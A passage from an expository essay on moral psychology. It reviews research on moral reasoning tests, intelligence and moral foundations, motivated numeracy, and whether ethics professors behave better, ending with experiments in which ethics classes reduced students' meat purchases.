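Kohlberg's student James Rest replaced the interview with a questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, partly because people are poor at explaining their own thinking. The current version has five dilemmas. In one, a father whose family is starving thinks about stealing food from a rich man who is hoarding it. For each dilemma, respondents rate the importance of 12 considerations and then rank the top four. The first choice earns four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The P score is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional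 considerations, so someone who gives them 20 of the 50 available points scores 40. A newer score, N2, also reflects how much lower people rate considerations of personal interest than postconventional ones. A few of the considerations sound impressive but are meaningless, which helps researchers identify people who choose items for how they sound.

DIT scores tend to rise with education. In large samples that run from junior high school to PhD level, education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation, according to *About the DIT*, published by the test's makers, the Center for the Study of Ethical Development. Across a dozen studies of 755 students, scores rose by 0.8 standard deviations between the first and last years of college. But Gungordu and colleagues (2023), who compiled average scores from 73,740 people, found that the general increase with education was inconsistent. In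 *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*, medical students moved away from postconventional reasoning, towards upholding laws and norms, once they began clinical training.

### Verbal skill, politics and conduct

Postconventional considerations are abstract, so people with good verbal skills may score higher simply because they understand them more easily. In Rest's early reviews, most correlations between scores and IQ or aptitude tests were between 0.2 and 0.5. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) found that gifted teenagers scored well above others their age, but concluded that verbal ability accounted for the difference.

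The test may also reward liberal politics. Respondents earn points for ranking considerations such as due process and basic rights highly, but a devout respondent earns none for ranking first the belief that only God may end a life. Scores typically correlate with political attitudes at 0.40 to 0.65. Rest set the upper end of the scale using professionals in political science and philosophy, who had the highest scores. In an experiment in the early 1980s, Nicholas Emler and colleagues asked conservative and moderate students to answer as a left-wing radical would, and the students' scores rose. The students had evidently understood the high-scoring considerations but did not find them the most important.

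The Center for the Study of Ethical Development replies that test scores predict behaviour and other outcomes better than verbal ability or politics alone. If so, the test measures something besides those two, but that is no reason to think that putting due process above God's will is better reasoning.

The Center counts 37 statistically significant results among 47 comparisons of scores with behaviour, which suggests a link but does not show how strong it is. A meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 72 studies of people aged 11 to 20, gives a better idea of its size. It found that young offenders reasoned less maturely than others, with a correlation of -0.34, which accounts for about 11 per cent of the variation. Some of this link may be due to offenders' weaker schooling and verbal skills.

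Moral identity, which is how central being a good person is to someone's view of themselves, only modestly predicts how morally they behave. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, combined 111 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between the two. Moral identity predicted behaviour no better than other psychological measures do.

### Intelligence and moral foundations

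According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgments come largely from quick intuitions about care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. The theory's supporters call care and equality the "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and the other four the "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

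Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2025) tested 1,320 adults in the United Kingdom in two studies. People who did better on verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning endorsed all six moral foundations less strongly. Dolan (2025) explains in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* that this was one of four possibilities the researchers set out to compare. The others were that intelligence makes no difference, strengthens every foundation, or strengthens the individualizing ones while weakening the rest.

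The links between intelligence and moral foundations were modest. Ethical Psychology's *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (2025) reproduces the study's abstract, which gives coefficients of -0.24 and -0.25 for the binding foundations and -0.19 and -0.18 for the individualizing ones. If these are correlations, intelligence accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the binding foundations and 3 or 4 per cent in the individualizing ones.

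The questionnaire cannot show that intelligent people are less moral, because it only asks people to rate how well 36 statements describe them or their opinions. One statement is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. Others are that hard workers should end up with more money, that children should learn to be loyal to their country, and that people should treat the body as something sacred. Rejecting equal incomes because they would discourage work does not make someone a worse person. The statements about equal pay and hard work also conflict, so a person who strongly agrees with both may not have considered them carefully.

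Careful people may also choose milder answers because they can think of exceptions. And if more intelligent people are less likely to agree with statements of any kind, they would score lower on every moral foundation, whatever they thought about morality. The weaker endorsement of care is the most troubling result, since few people would defend caring less about suffering. But Zakharin and Bates relied on self-reports and did not check whether more intelligent participants gave less to charity or treated their neighbours worse.

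Results from a different kind of questionnaire are more flattering to intelligent people. In research that PsyPost describes in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, more intelligent people placed more emphasis on benevolence and on universalism, which is concern for the welfare of everyone, and less on tradition, security and conformity. The results may differ partly because studies of values often score each value relative to a person's other values, so someone who feels less strongly about everything can still put benevolence first. In both sets of results, more intelligent people are less attached to tradition.

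### Intelligence and sacrificial dilemmas

Intelligence might also draw people towards a particular moral theory. Some psychologists think that people who would push the man in the footbridge case decide to do so through deliberate reasoning, which overrides an emotional aversion to harming him. If that is right, we might expect more intelligent people to give more consequentialist answers.

Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, tested this in three studies with 675 participants. Belgian students had 12 minutes to solve 45 logic problems, and North American adults took a ten-word vocabulary test. In two of the studies, participants rated both options in ten dilemmas like the trolley problem. In the other, they judged cases such as torturing someone to stop a bomb and torturing someone to stop them vandalising a bus stop. Comparing answers to these two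 kinds of torture case helps to separate people who weigh consequences from people who do not mind harming others.

Across the three studies, intelligence had a correlation of -0.02 with consequentialist answers and no reliable link with deontological ones. Some earlier studies found that people who did well on maths riddles with tempting wrong answers gave more consequentialist answers, but correlations in this earlier research ranged from 0.39 in a sample of 41 people to zero in a sample of 246. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that any real link comes from a willingness to think hard, which these riddles also measure, and has little to do with ability. They caution that their result may not apply to real decisions or to other parts of consequentialism, such as giving strangers' interests the same weight as one's own.

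### Prejudice and tolerance

People with lower cognitive ability tend to express more prejudice. In a meta-analysis, Onraet and colleagues (2015) found that ability correlated at -0.28 with ethnocentrism, the preference for one's own ethnic group, and at -0.30 with authoritarianism. The correlation with conservatism was only -0.13. *Does Lower Cognitive Ability Predict Greater Prejudice?*, a review of this research, explains the link with prejudice through socially conservative attitudes, which people with lower ability are more likely to hold and which are associated with greater prejudice.

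These results depend on which groups researchers ask about. Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford (2016) analysed a representative survey in which 5,914 Americans rated their feelings towards a wide range of groups. People with lower verbal ability were colder towards groups seen as liberal or unconventional, and towards groups whose members had little choice about belonging, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher verbal ability were colder towards groups that people choose to join and that are seen as conservative and conventional, such as Christian fundamentalists. Overall, people with low and high verbal ability showed about the same amount of bias.

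Disliking people for their opinions is morally easier to defend than disliking them for their ancestry, and a person may reasonably object to what fundamentalists teach. But the survey gives little support to the idea that intelligence makes people more tolerant in general.

### The effects of schooling

Better-educated people are usually more liberal on social questions, but they may have been so before they enrolled. Raising the school-leaving age offers one way to test this, because people born just after the cut-off have to stay in school longer than those born just before it, and the two groups are otherwise very similar. Cavaillé and Marshall (2019) compared such groups in several Western European countries and found that the extra schooling made people less hostile to immigration later in life. This is good evidence that schooling has an effect, but only on attitudes to immigration,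 and only for teenagers who would otherwise have left school.

University seems to have a smaller effect. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (2022) compared British graduates with their siblings, who shared much of their upbringing. Between adolescence and adulthood, graduates' attitudes often changed more than other people's, or changed in the opposite direction. But after accounting for family background and earlier attitudes, the study found that a degree had only a small effect, and not always a liberal one.

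In *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,769 young people from Minnesota families at ages 17, 24 and 29 about topics such as obscenity, religious authority and strict parenting. At 17, intelligence was unrelated to how traditional their views were. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* that those who later went to a four-year university were slightly more traditional at that age than the rest.

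During their twenties, the college-educated participants became less traditional, and the most intelligent of them changed the most. Participants who never went to college became slightly more traditional, regardless of their intelligence. Among 3,291 of the participants' parents, intelligence was likewise strongly linked to progressive views only in those who had been to college.

Intelligence alone does not seem to lead people to progressive views, because clever people who skipped college did not move towards them. Isen and colleagues think that bright students may absorb more of what their professors teach, including the habit of questioning the existing social order. They also consider the possibility that bright students are quicker to notice and adopt the opinions that carry prestige on campus. On either explanation, the direction of the change depends partly on the college, so a university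 with a different outlook might move its brightest students towards different views. The study cannot rule out other causes. For example, people who skip college often marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional. The participants were also mostly white and from one part of the United States.

College may also make people more certain of their moral views. Broćić and Miles (2021), in *College and the “Culture War”*, used four waves of a survey of young Americans and found that higher education made most students' moral concerns more liberal. It also made them less inclined to relativism and more inclined to moral absolutism, the view that moral standards hold regardless of circumstances or culture. Both effects were strongest among graduate students and those who studied the humanities, arts or social sciences. Graduates may therefore agree more with one another,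 as philosophers do about abortion, but less with everyone else.

### Motivated numeracy

Many moral disputes depend partly on facts. Two people who both want fewer murders may disagree about banning concealed handguns because they disagree about what a ban would do. If cognitive ability helps people read the evidence correctly, it should narrow such disputes. The legal scholar Dan Kahan suspected that it can instead widen them, because more able people are better at finding support for what their side already believes.

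Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), tested this on 1,111 American adults. They first measured the participants' politics and their numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, using nine problems. Participants then saw the results of an invented study, such as this one of cities with and without a handgun ban:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
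|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with a ban (223 out of 298) and in 84 per cent of those without (107 out of 128), so cities with a ban did better. At first glance the ban looks harmful, because crime rose in 223 of the cities that had one and fell in only 75. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that the obvious shortcuts would give the wrong answer. For some participants they swapped the column headings, which made the ban look helpful at first glance and harmful on a proper reading. Others saw the same numbers in a study of a skin cream, with the headings in either order. Each participant saw only one version and had to say which conclusion the results supported.

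Fifty-nine per cent of participants got the problem wrong. When it was about skin cream, numeracy helped regardless of politics, and about three-quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When it was about a handgun ban, only 57 per cent of that group did, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a person's politics. If the figures showed that the ban reduced crime, highly numerate liberals were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate liberals to answer correctly. If the figures showed that it increased crime, they were only 11 points more likely, a difference that could have been due to chance. Conservatives showed the reverse pattern, with numeracy giving an advantage of 21 points when the figures showed an increase in crime and 3 points when they showed a decrease.

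Partisanship made more difference among the most numerate people. They were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their side, compared with 25 points for less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues argue that one voter's mistaken belief about guns has almost no effect on crime, but a belief that offends friends and colleagues can harm that voter personally. So people accept a quick reading of the data if it suits their side, and work through the numbers only if it doesn't. The 20-point difference between the two groups is imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points either way.

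Later studies have mostly failed to find the larger gap among able people. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had argued that such failures might come from small or unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues recruited 2,355 people from a representative American panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They used the same numbers and covered gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

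People were still about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't, but numeracy helped by almost exactly the same amount in both cases. On gun control alone, political bias was weaker among the more numerate, although with about 470 people per topic that difference could easily be chance. This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, and it suggests that ability usually helps people read unwelcome evidence too, without removing their bias.

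Some of the apparent bias may also come from what people already believe about the question. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, gave the gun and skin-cream problems to 1,000 American adults. They found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by their earlier opinion on whether gun control reduces crime, but not when they sorted them by political identity. They also showed people the figures as number lines of equal length, each divided into the share of cities where crime rose and the share where it fell. People were 75 per cent more accurate with the lines than with the table, whether or not the answer suited their politics.

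## Whether ethicists behave better than other professors

Studying how ethics professors behave is one way to find out whether moral reasoning improves conduct, which a questionnaire about moral opinions cannot show. These professors do a lot of moral reasoning, teaching arguments about lying, famine relief and eating animals year after year. Aristotle wrote that the aim of studying ethics was "to become good", and the ancient Confucians and Stoics hoped for the same. If they were right, an ethics professor should behave at least slightly better than a professor of logic or chemistry.

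Schwitzgebel has studied philosophers' conduct, mostly with the philosopher Joshua Rust. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) set out two assumptions behind comparing ethicists with other professors. The first is that ethicists reflect on practical moral questions more often or more skilfully than their colleagues do. The second is that the two groups are alike in everything else that affects conduct.

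Comparing ethicists with other professors is much more useful than comparing them with the general public. Other professors have similar jobs, salaries and schooling, so a difference between them and ethicists would be easier to trace to ethics. In one of these studies, about 96 per cent of the professors voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 62 per cent of eligible Americans, but turnout was similarly high among professors outside ethics.

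These studies compare professors in different departments, so they cannot test the effect of intelligence itself. They only show whether extra moral reasoning goes with better conduct among people who are already good at reasoning.

### Library books, emails and conference manners

Ethicists are too few and too scattered to bring into a laboratory, so Schwitzgebel and his colleagues relied heavily on public records and on watching people at conferences. *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013) describes the first study, in which Schwitzgebel searched the catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for 275 fairly obscure philosophy books, of the kind borrowed mostly by specialists. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5 per cent were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 per cent of the other philosophy books. Classic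 ethics texts from before the twentieth century were also more likely to be missing than comparable works. However, a catalogue does not show who has a missing book, and students may have taken some of them.

Voting records from five American states show that ethicists voted about as often as other philosophers and professors in other departments, with each group averaging about 1.1 votes a year. Political scientists voted 10 to 15 per cent more often, so the method could detect differences between fields.

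Rust and Schwitzgebel tested how professors treat students by sending the professors more than 3,000 short emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, asking about things like office hours. Ethicists answered 62 per cent, other philosophers 59 per cent and other professors 58 per cent, differences that could easily be due to chance.

At meetings of the American Philosophical Association (APA), observers counted how often audience members talked during a paper, let the door slam, or left cups and handouts behind. Audiences at ethics sessions were no more courteous than those at other sessions. Speakers in ethics sessions were also no more likely than other speakers to have paid the registration fee, which the APA could not enforce at the time.

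Schwitzgebel and Rust also asked philosophers at one of these meetings to rate the moral behaviour of two colleagues from their own department, an ethicist and a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology. Alphabetical order determined which colleagues they rated, so they could not choose a favourite. Forty-four per cent rated the ethicist higher, 30 per cent rated the ethicist lower and 26 per cent saw no difference. The slight preference for ethicists came mainly from respondents who worked on ethics themselves.

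### Meat, blood and charity

To study conduct that leaves no public record, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire in 2009 to 980 professors in five states. They received 573 replies, from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. The questions covered moral opinions first, then the respondents' own behaviour. Because people tend to flatter themselves, Schwitzgebel and Rust paired vague questions, such as how often someone eats meat, with specific ones, such as what they had for dinner last night.

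*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) brings together these answers and the earlier observations. The table shows the percentage of each group, or of the books, emails or people observed, that fell short of a norm, so lower is better.

| Measure | Ethicists (%) | Other philosophers (%) | Other professors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed books missing or over a year late | 8.5 | 5.7 | – |
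| Did not pay the conference fee | 26 | 24 | – |
| Left a cup behind at a conference session | 17 | 18 | – |
| Did not answer a student's email | 38 | 41 | 42 |
| No contact with their mother for over 30 days | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Ate a mammal's meat at their last evening meal | 37 | 33 | 45 |
| Not an organ donor | 32 | 35 | 31 |
| Eligible, but gave no blood in 2008 or 2009 | 87 | 86 | 90 |
| Gave less than 3 per cent of income to charity | 34 | 58 | 37 |

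Charity is the only measure on which ethicists and other philosophers differed greatly, and another test of generosity gave the opposite result. Half of the questionnaires came with a promise of a ten-dollar donation to a charity of the respondent's choice for returning them. Ethicists replied at the same rate, 59 per cent, with or without the promise, while the response rate of other philosophers rose from 59 to 67 per cent. Either the other philosophers were more generous than their answers suggested, or ten dollars was too little to measure generosity.

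### The combined result

Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 measures of behaviour because a real difference could be too small for any single one to detect. Ethicists fell short of the norm in 1,763 of 8,477 observations (20.8 per cent) and other philosophers in 2,022 of 9,568 (21.1 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points lower for ethicists to 0.8 points higher. Even at the lower end of that interval, ethicists would on average fall short only about 7 per cent less often than other philosophers.

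That interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats every observation as independent, but someone who leaves a cup under a chair may well leave a handout there too, and one professor could receive three of the emails. About 70 per cent of the observations come from conferences and student emails. Schwitzgebel and Rust, who call the collection "hodge-podge", repeated the analysis with equal weight for each measure. Ethicists then fell short 30.1 per cent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 per cent. Leaving out the question about giving to charity would reverse this small difference, with averages of about 29.9 per cent for ethicists and 29.4 per cent for other philosophers.

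Much larger differences remain possible on particular issues. For the share who ate meat at their last evening meal, the interval runs from 5.6 percentage points lower among ethicists than among other philosophers to 13.6 points higher. A survey of this size could therefore miss a moderate effect of ethics on diet.

The result also depends on which norms are counted. Someone who thinks that voting is optional and eating beef is harmless will not accept this count as a measure of morality. *Why Aren't Ethicists More Ethical* (Blog of the APA, 2019) raises the more general objection that philosophers do not agree about what a good person is like, whereas doctors mostly agree about what a healthy person is like. Its author still believes the finding. Schwitzgebel and Rust can reply that most American ethicists endorse some of the disputed norms, including those on eating meat and belonging to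 a professional society. For those norms, the count measures whether ethicists do what most of them call good, whether or not they are right about it.

Leaving out the two most disputed norms, on eating meat and society membership, makes little difference to the survey's results. On a summary score without them, ethicists averaged 3.0 out of 5, other philosophers 2.8 and other professors 3.1. Ethicists also don't seem to be a mix of unusually well-behaved and unusually badly behaved people, because scores on the fuller version of this summary varied just as much in the other two groups.

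*Nazi Philosophers, World War I, and the Grand Wisdom Hypothesis* (2020) is about the graver matter of philosophers and Nazism, and in it Schwitzgebel concedes that most of the violations he and his colleagues had examined were minor. Someone who leaves a coffee cup in a seminar room might still risk a career to expose fraud. But small lapses are common enough to compare, while serious wrongs are too rare and too well hidden to count among a few hundred professors. Some of the measures also involve more substantial behavior. A professor earning $80,000 who gives away 10 per cent of it instead of 3 per cent gives $5,600 more every year.

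### Stricter opinions and ordinary dinners

Ethicists differ from their colleagues in what they say is right. In the 2009 survey, 60 per cent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers and 19 per cent of other professors. Yet 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, and the differences between the groups in what they had eaten could have been due to chance. The contrast between opinion and behaviour was sharper among women philosophers born in 1960 or later, a group of fewer than 30 people. Of these, 81 per cent called eating meat bad, but 38 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal, about the same as everyone else.

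Professors' moral opinions were related to their diet. Of the ethicists who called eating meat bad, 27 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of the other ethicists. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23 and 51 per cent. If ethicists of each opinion had eaten meat as often as the non-philosophers who shared it, about 34 per cent would have done so, which is close to the actual 37. However, other philosophers condemned eating meat less often than ethicists did but ate it no more often. The influence between opinion and diet may also run in either direction, since a person who never much liked beef can condemn eating it without giving up much.

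Twenty-seven per cent of ethicists said that they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20 per cent of other philosophers and 13 per cent of other professors. But respondents seem to have understated how much meat they usually ate. Of those who reported one meat meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten meat the previous evening, when at most one in seven (14 per cent) would be expected to have done so.

Ethicists also set a higher standard for charity. Only 9 per cent said that the typical professor had no need to donate, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Ethicists who named a figure above zero suggested 5.9 per cent of income on average, compared with 4.8 per cent in the other groups. But among people who gave anything, ethicists reported giving 3.7 per cent of their income, and professors outside philosophy reported 3.6 per cent. Ethicists' opinions about how much to give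 also correlated less strongly with their own giving (0.33) than non-philosophers' opinions did with theirs (0.62).

The pattern was reversed for voting. The correlation between thinking it good to vote and voting was 0.36 for ethicists and 0.01 for non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that, for all the issues combined, the correlation between attitude and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors. These differences were well within the range of chance, so ethicists did not live up to their opinions any more consistently than their colleagues.

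All three groups overrated their own behaviour. About half of the respondents claimed to answer every email from a student. Of the 122 who claimed this, took the survey online and received all three test emails, only 31 per cent answered all three. Some later explained that they had taken "student" to mean one whose name they recognised.

### Replications in Europe and China

Until 2019, all of these findings came from one research group. That year, Schoenegger and Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries (*The moral behavior of ethics professors*). Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. This time their opinions were not consistently stricter, and on some issues they were more lenient. The exception was vegetarianism. Ethicists took a stricter view of eating meat and reported eating less of it.

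Hou, Ding and Yu (2022), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, ran the survey in mainland China. They contacted 4,482 professors and received 368 usable responses, or 8 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in the United States and about 30 per cent in the German-speaking countries. Ethicists were nearly three times as likely to reply as the other groups. With so few responses, the results describe professors who answer surveys on ethics better than they describe Chinese professors in general. The study also relied entirely on self-reports.

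Even so, the results were mostly similar to earlier findings. Chinese ethicists reported much the same conduct as their colleagues on organ donation, blood donation, student emails and contact with their mothers. Hou and colleagues added three questions inspired by Confucian virtues, about breaking appointments, behaving disrespectfully when the national flag is raised, and lying. These showed no difference between the groups either, but the appointments question could not have shown one, because all 368 respondents gave the same answer.

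Ethicists appeared to behave better on some measures. Seventy-six per cent of them paid dues to their main academic society, compared with 43 per cent of other philosophers and 44 per cent of other professors. Ethicists also reported giving more to charity than other philosophers, 7.0 per cent of income against 3.9, though this result was sensitive to how Hou and colleagues classified people who worked in more than one field. They ate meat at 5.2 meals a week, compared with 6.6 for professors outside philosophy, but there was no clear difference in whether they had eaten meat at their last dinner.

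The most striking difference was between countries. Most American ethicists rated eating mammals' meat as bad, but only five of the 368 Chinese respondents did, one of them an ethicist. Most of the Chinese respondents called it morally neutral. Ethicists in both countries reason about morality for a living, so on this question the culture and books around a philosopher seem to matter more than the amount of reasoning.

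### Why so much reasoning might change so little

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that moral reasoning rarely governs conduct, and that people instead act on emotion and intuition and think up their reasons afterwards. He compares reasoning to a rider on an elephant, who mostly has to go where the elephant goes, and to a lawyer who argues whatever case the client brings. Haidt cites the studies of ethicists as support, and Rust and Schwitzgebel agree that the results fit his view.

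Many ethicists who eat steak think that eating it is wrong. Their reasoning, or something else about their profession, seems to have changed their opinions in a direction that is inconvenient for them. That is hard to explain if ethicists only make up reasons for what they were going to do anyway, because those who eat steak should then conclude that there is nothing wrong with it.

Another possibility is that reasoning improves conduct only on the few questions that someone studies closely. Professors already know that they should answer students, so studying ethics is unlikely to make them answer more often. Eating meat is different, because custom permits it and the case against it takes some argument. The German-speaking vegetarians fit this explanation. Sessions on environmental ethics offer weaker support. Three per cent of their audience left rubbish behind, compared with 12 per cent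 elsewhere, but the 3 per cent was two people out of 67, and people who hate litter may be drawn to environmental ethics.

Rust and Schwitzgebel also suggest that much moral reasoning is about what one can get away with. A man lying on the sofa while his wife washes up knows it would be better to help. He asks himself whether he may stay where he is, given that he cooked yesterday and has had a long day. If he reasons well, he will sometimes get up when he would otherwise have stayed, and sometimes the reverse. He might do fewer things that are actually wrong without doing more good overall, and a count of votes and blood donations would not show the change.

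Another possibility is that reasoning does harm as often as good. A philosopher may talk herself into voting in a minor local election she wanted to skip, and a week later find a clever excuse for keeping a library book. Rust and Schwitzgebel mention Robespierre, who may have persuaded himself that the Committee of Public Safety was for the best and so done evil he would otherwise have avoided. Training in ethics would make someone better at arguing for both good and bad behavior.

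This would explain the averages only if the good and harmful effects of reasoning happened to cancel out for answering emails, donating blood, voting and paying conference fees alike. A simpler explanation is that reasoning has little effect on any of these behaviors. If ethicists often bent their principles to fit their habits, their principles should also match their behavior unusually well. This was true for voting, but not for charity or overall.

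In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2018), Schwitzgebel proposes that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers. This would explain how ethicists can hold strict opinions and still behave like everyone else. An ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong concludes that she is morally worse than she thought, but she concludes the same about her colleagues who eat meat. She still compares to them as she did before, so she feels little pressure to stop eating meat.

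However, people can behave like their peers without aiming to. Professors at the same university have similar incomes, canteens and working hours, which could be enough to produce similar habits. Nobody in the surveys was asked how good they were trying to be. A better test would be to follow ethicists who move to a department full of vegetarians, although colleagues can change a person's tastes as well as how good they try to be.

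Perhaps we should not expect ethicists to behave better than other professors, because their job is to find out what is right, not to do it. Randy Cohen, who wrote a newspaper column on ethics, makes this defence in a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2013). Cohen says that sports writers need not be able to hit a curveball, and that nobody hired him to personify virtue. He admits that the defence is self-serving. His work did make him acutely aware of his own failings, which he found demoralising.

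*Cheeseburger ethics* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) considers an argument that ethics benefits from this separation between ethicists' conclusions and their conduct. If ethicists had to live by every conclusion they published, they would have a motive to avoid demanding ones, and a scholar fond of cheeseburgers would be a poor judge of the case for vegetarianism. That may be a good reason not to require ethicists to live by their conclusions, but it does not explain why someone who sincerely accepts the argument against eating meat is not more moved by it.

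If an interest in theory were the explanation, ethicists who study practical questions should behave better than those who study abstract ones. Schwitzgebel and Rust scored ethicists' conduct out of 8, with higher scores for better behavior. Specialists in applied ethics, which covers topics such as abortion and global poverty, averaged 4.7, as did specialists in general theories of right and wrong. Those who study the nature of morality averaged 4.6. The groups overlapped and had only 100 to 150 members each, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one.

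Hou and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that all these studies test the effect of being an ethicist rather than the effect of reflection. Nobody has measured how much ethicists think about their own conduct. An ethicist who spends the day on the semantics of "ought" may think less than a nurse does about how to treat a sick neighbour.

People who choose ethics may also differ from other professors before they start. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine students whose moral feelings are weaker than other people's, and who take up ethics to work out by argument what others seem to know without trying. If such people are common in the profession, years of study may have raised them to the average, and the studies would miss a real improvement. But ethics may just as easily attract unusually conscientious students, in which case their ordinary conduct as professors would mean that studying it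 had done them no good, or even some harm. Surveys of established professors cannot distinguish these possibilities because they are conducted decades after the professors chose their field. Randomly assigning students to an ethics class avoids this problem because the students don't choose whether to take it.

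## Whether teaching ethics changes what students do

Before 2020, nobody seems to have run a controlled experiment on whether university philosophy classes change what students do outside the classroom. Such an experiment needs hundreds of students, teachers who will let a researcher decide what some of them study, and a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on students' own reports. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, used receipts from campus restaurants to measure conduct.

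The three philosophers disagreed about what they would find. Peter Singer, known for his arguments for vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had found in surveys that ethicists ate meat about as often as their colleagues.

### The meat experiments

The experiment took place in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat, and the others the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The charity groups read an article by Singer, who argues that people should give to effective charities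 instead of spending the money on luxuries. Each group then spent 50 minutes discussing its article with a teaching assistant, who presented considerations on both sides. Students could also watch a short campaigning film at home.

Of the 1,143 students who attended, 495 had used their student cards at restaurants that kept itemised receipts. This gave the researchers 13,642 purchases from before and after the class. In *Yep, It Replicates!* (2021), Schwitzgebel says that the students did not know about the tracking, so they had no reason to change their orders to please him.

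*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) repeated the experiment with three courses. This time every group studied meat ethics, and the researchers compared them with students outside the courses. The table shows the percentage of purchases that contained meat before and after the class. Purchases of at least $4.99 were more likely to be full meals.

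| Students | All purchases (%) | Purchases of at least $4.99 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First study, meat groups | 28 → 25 | 52 → 45 |
| First study, charity groups | 28 → 29 | 52 → 52 |
| Replication, all meat groups | 30 → 23 | 51 → 42 |
| Replication, groups that saw a film | 30 → 21 | 51 → 37 |
| Replication, groups without the film | 30 → 25 | 50 → 47 |
| Replication, comparison students | 31 → 30 | 52 → 53 |

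In the first study, many students seem to have cut back on meat a little, but only one clearly went from buying meat to buying none. Some of the change may not have been towards vegetarian meals, since a student who bought crisps and an iced coffee instead of a chicken sandwich also counted as avoiding meat.

The first study's assignment of students was not fully random. In spring, the researchers came close by filling paired discussion groups evenly, but they could not do this in autumn, when two-thirds of the students with receipts took the courses. One person's purchases also tend to be similar, so a few students who often bought burgers could distort the totals. After allowing for this, and for general differences between groups and periods, the drop in larger purchases was still statistically significant, but the drop in all purchases fell just short of significance.

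In a separate test, students received a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant. In each group, 10 per cent of those who used it bought a meal without meat or fish. But students redeemed only 373 vouchers, which left a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a change as large as the one in the receipts.

The replication also had weaknesses. Of the 730 students who attended, only 113 had usable receipts. The 226 comparison students had neighbouring student numbers, so they had probably enrolled at about the same time, but the study did not assign students to the groups at random. The comparison students had not signed up for these philosophy courses, and students who do may be easier to persuade by argument. Still, the two groups had bought meat about equally often before the class, and only the philosophy students' purchases changed afterwards.

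### What moved the students

All the teaching assistants who led the meat groups in the first study were vegetarians, and over half of their students watched at least part of the film. Either the assistants or the film could have influenced students more than Rachels's argument did. For the replication, the researchers therefore recruited mostly assistants who ate meat. They showed the film, which included footage from factory farms, in half of the groups and asked the assistants to keep discussions in the other groups fairly unemotional.

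The film made no clear difference to what students thought. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 35 to 51 per cent in the groups that saw the film and from 37 to 56 per cent in the others. At the end of the class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours. Thirty-six per cent of those who saw the film did so, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

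Purchases fell by nine points in the groups that saw the film and by five in the groups that didn't, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The drop without the film was barely statistically significant, and for larger purchases it was not significant. So reading and discussion can probably change what students buy without a film, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the class as a whole had an effect.

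The assistants' own diets made little difference to what students bought. Meat fell from 30 to 23 per cent of purchases among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28 to 23 per cent among students with meat-eating ones. But when assistants told the class what they ate, 31 per cent of the vegetarians' students pledged, compared with 20 per cent of the meat-eaters' students. Pledge rates ranged from 5 to 79 per cent between groups. In one class, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

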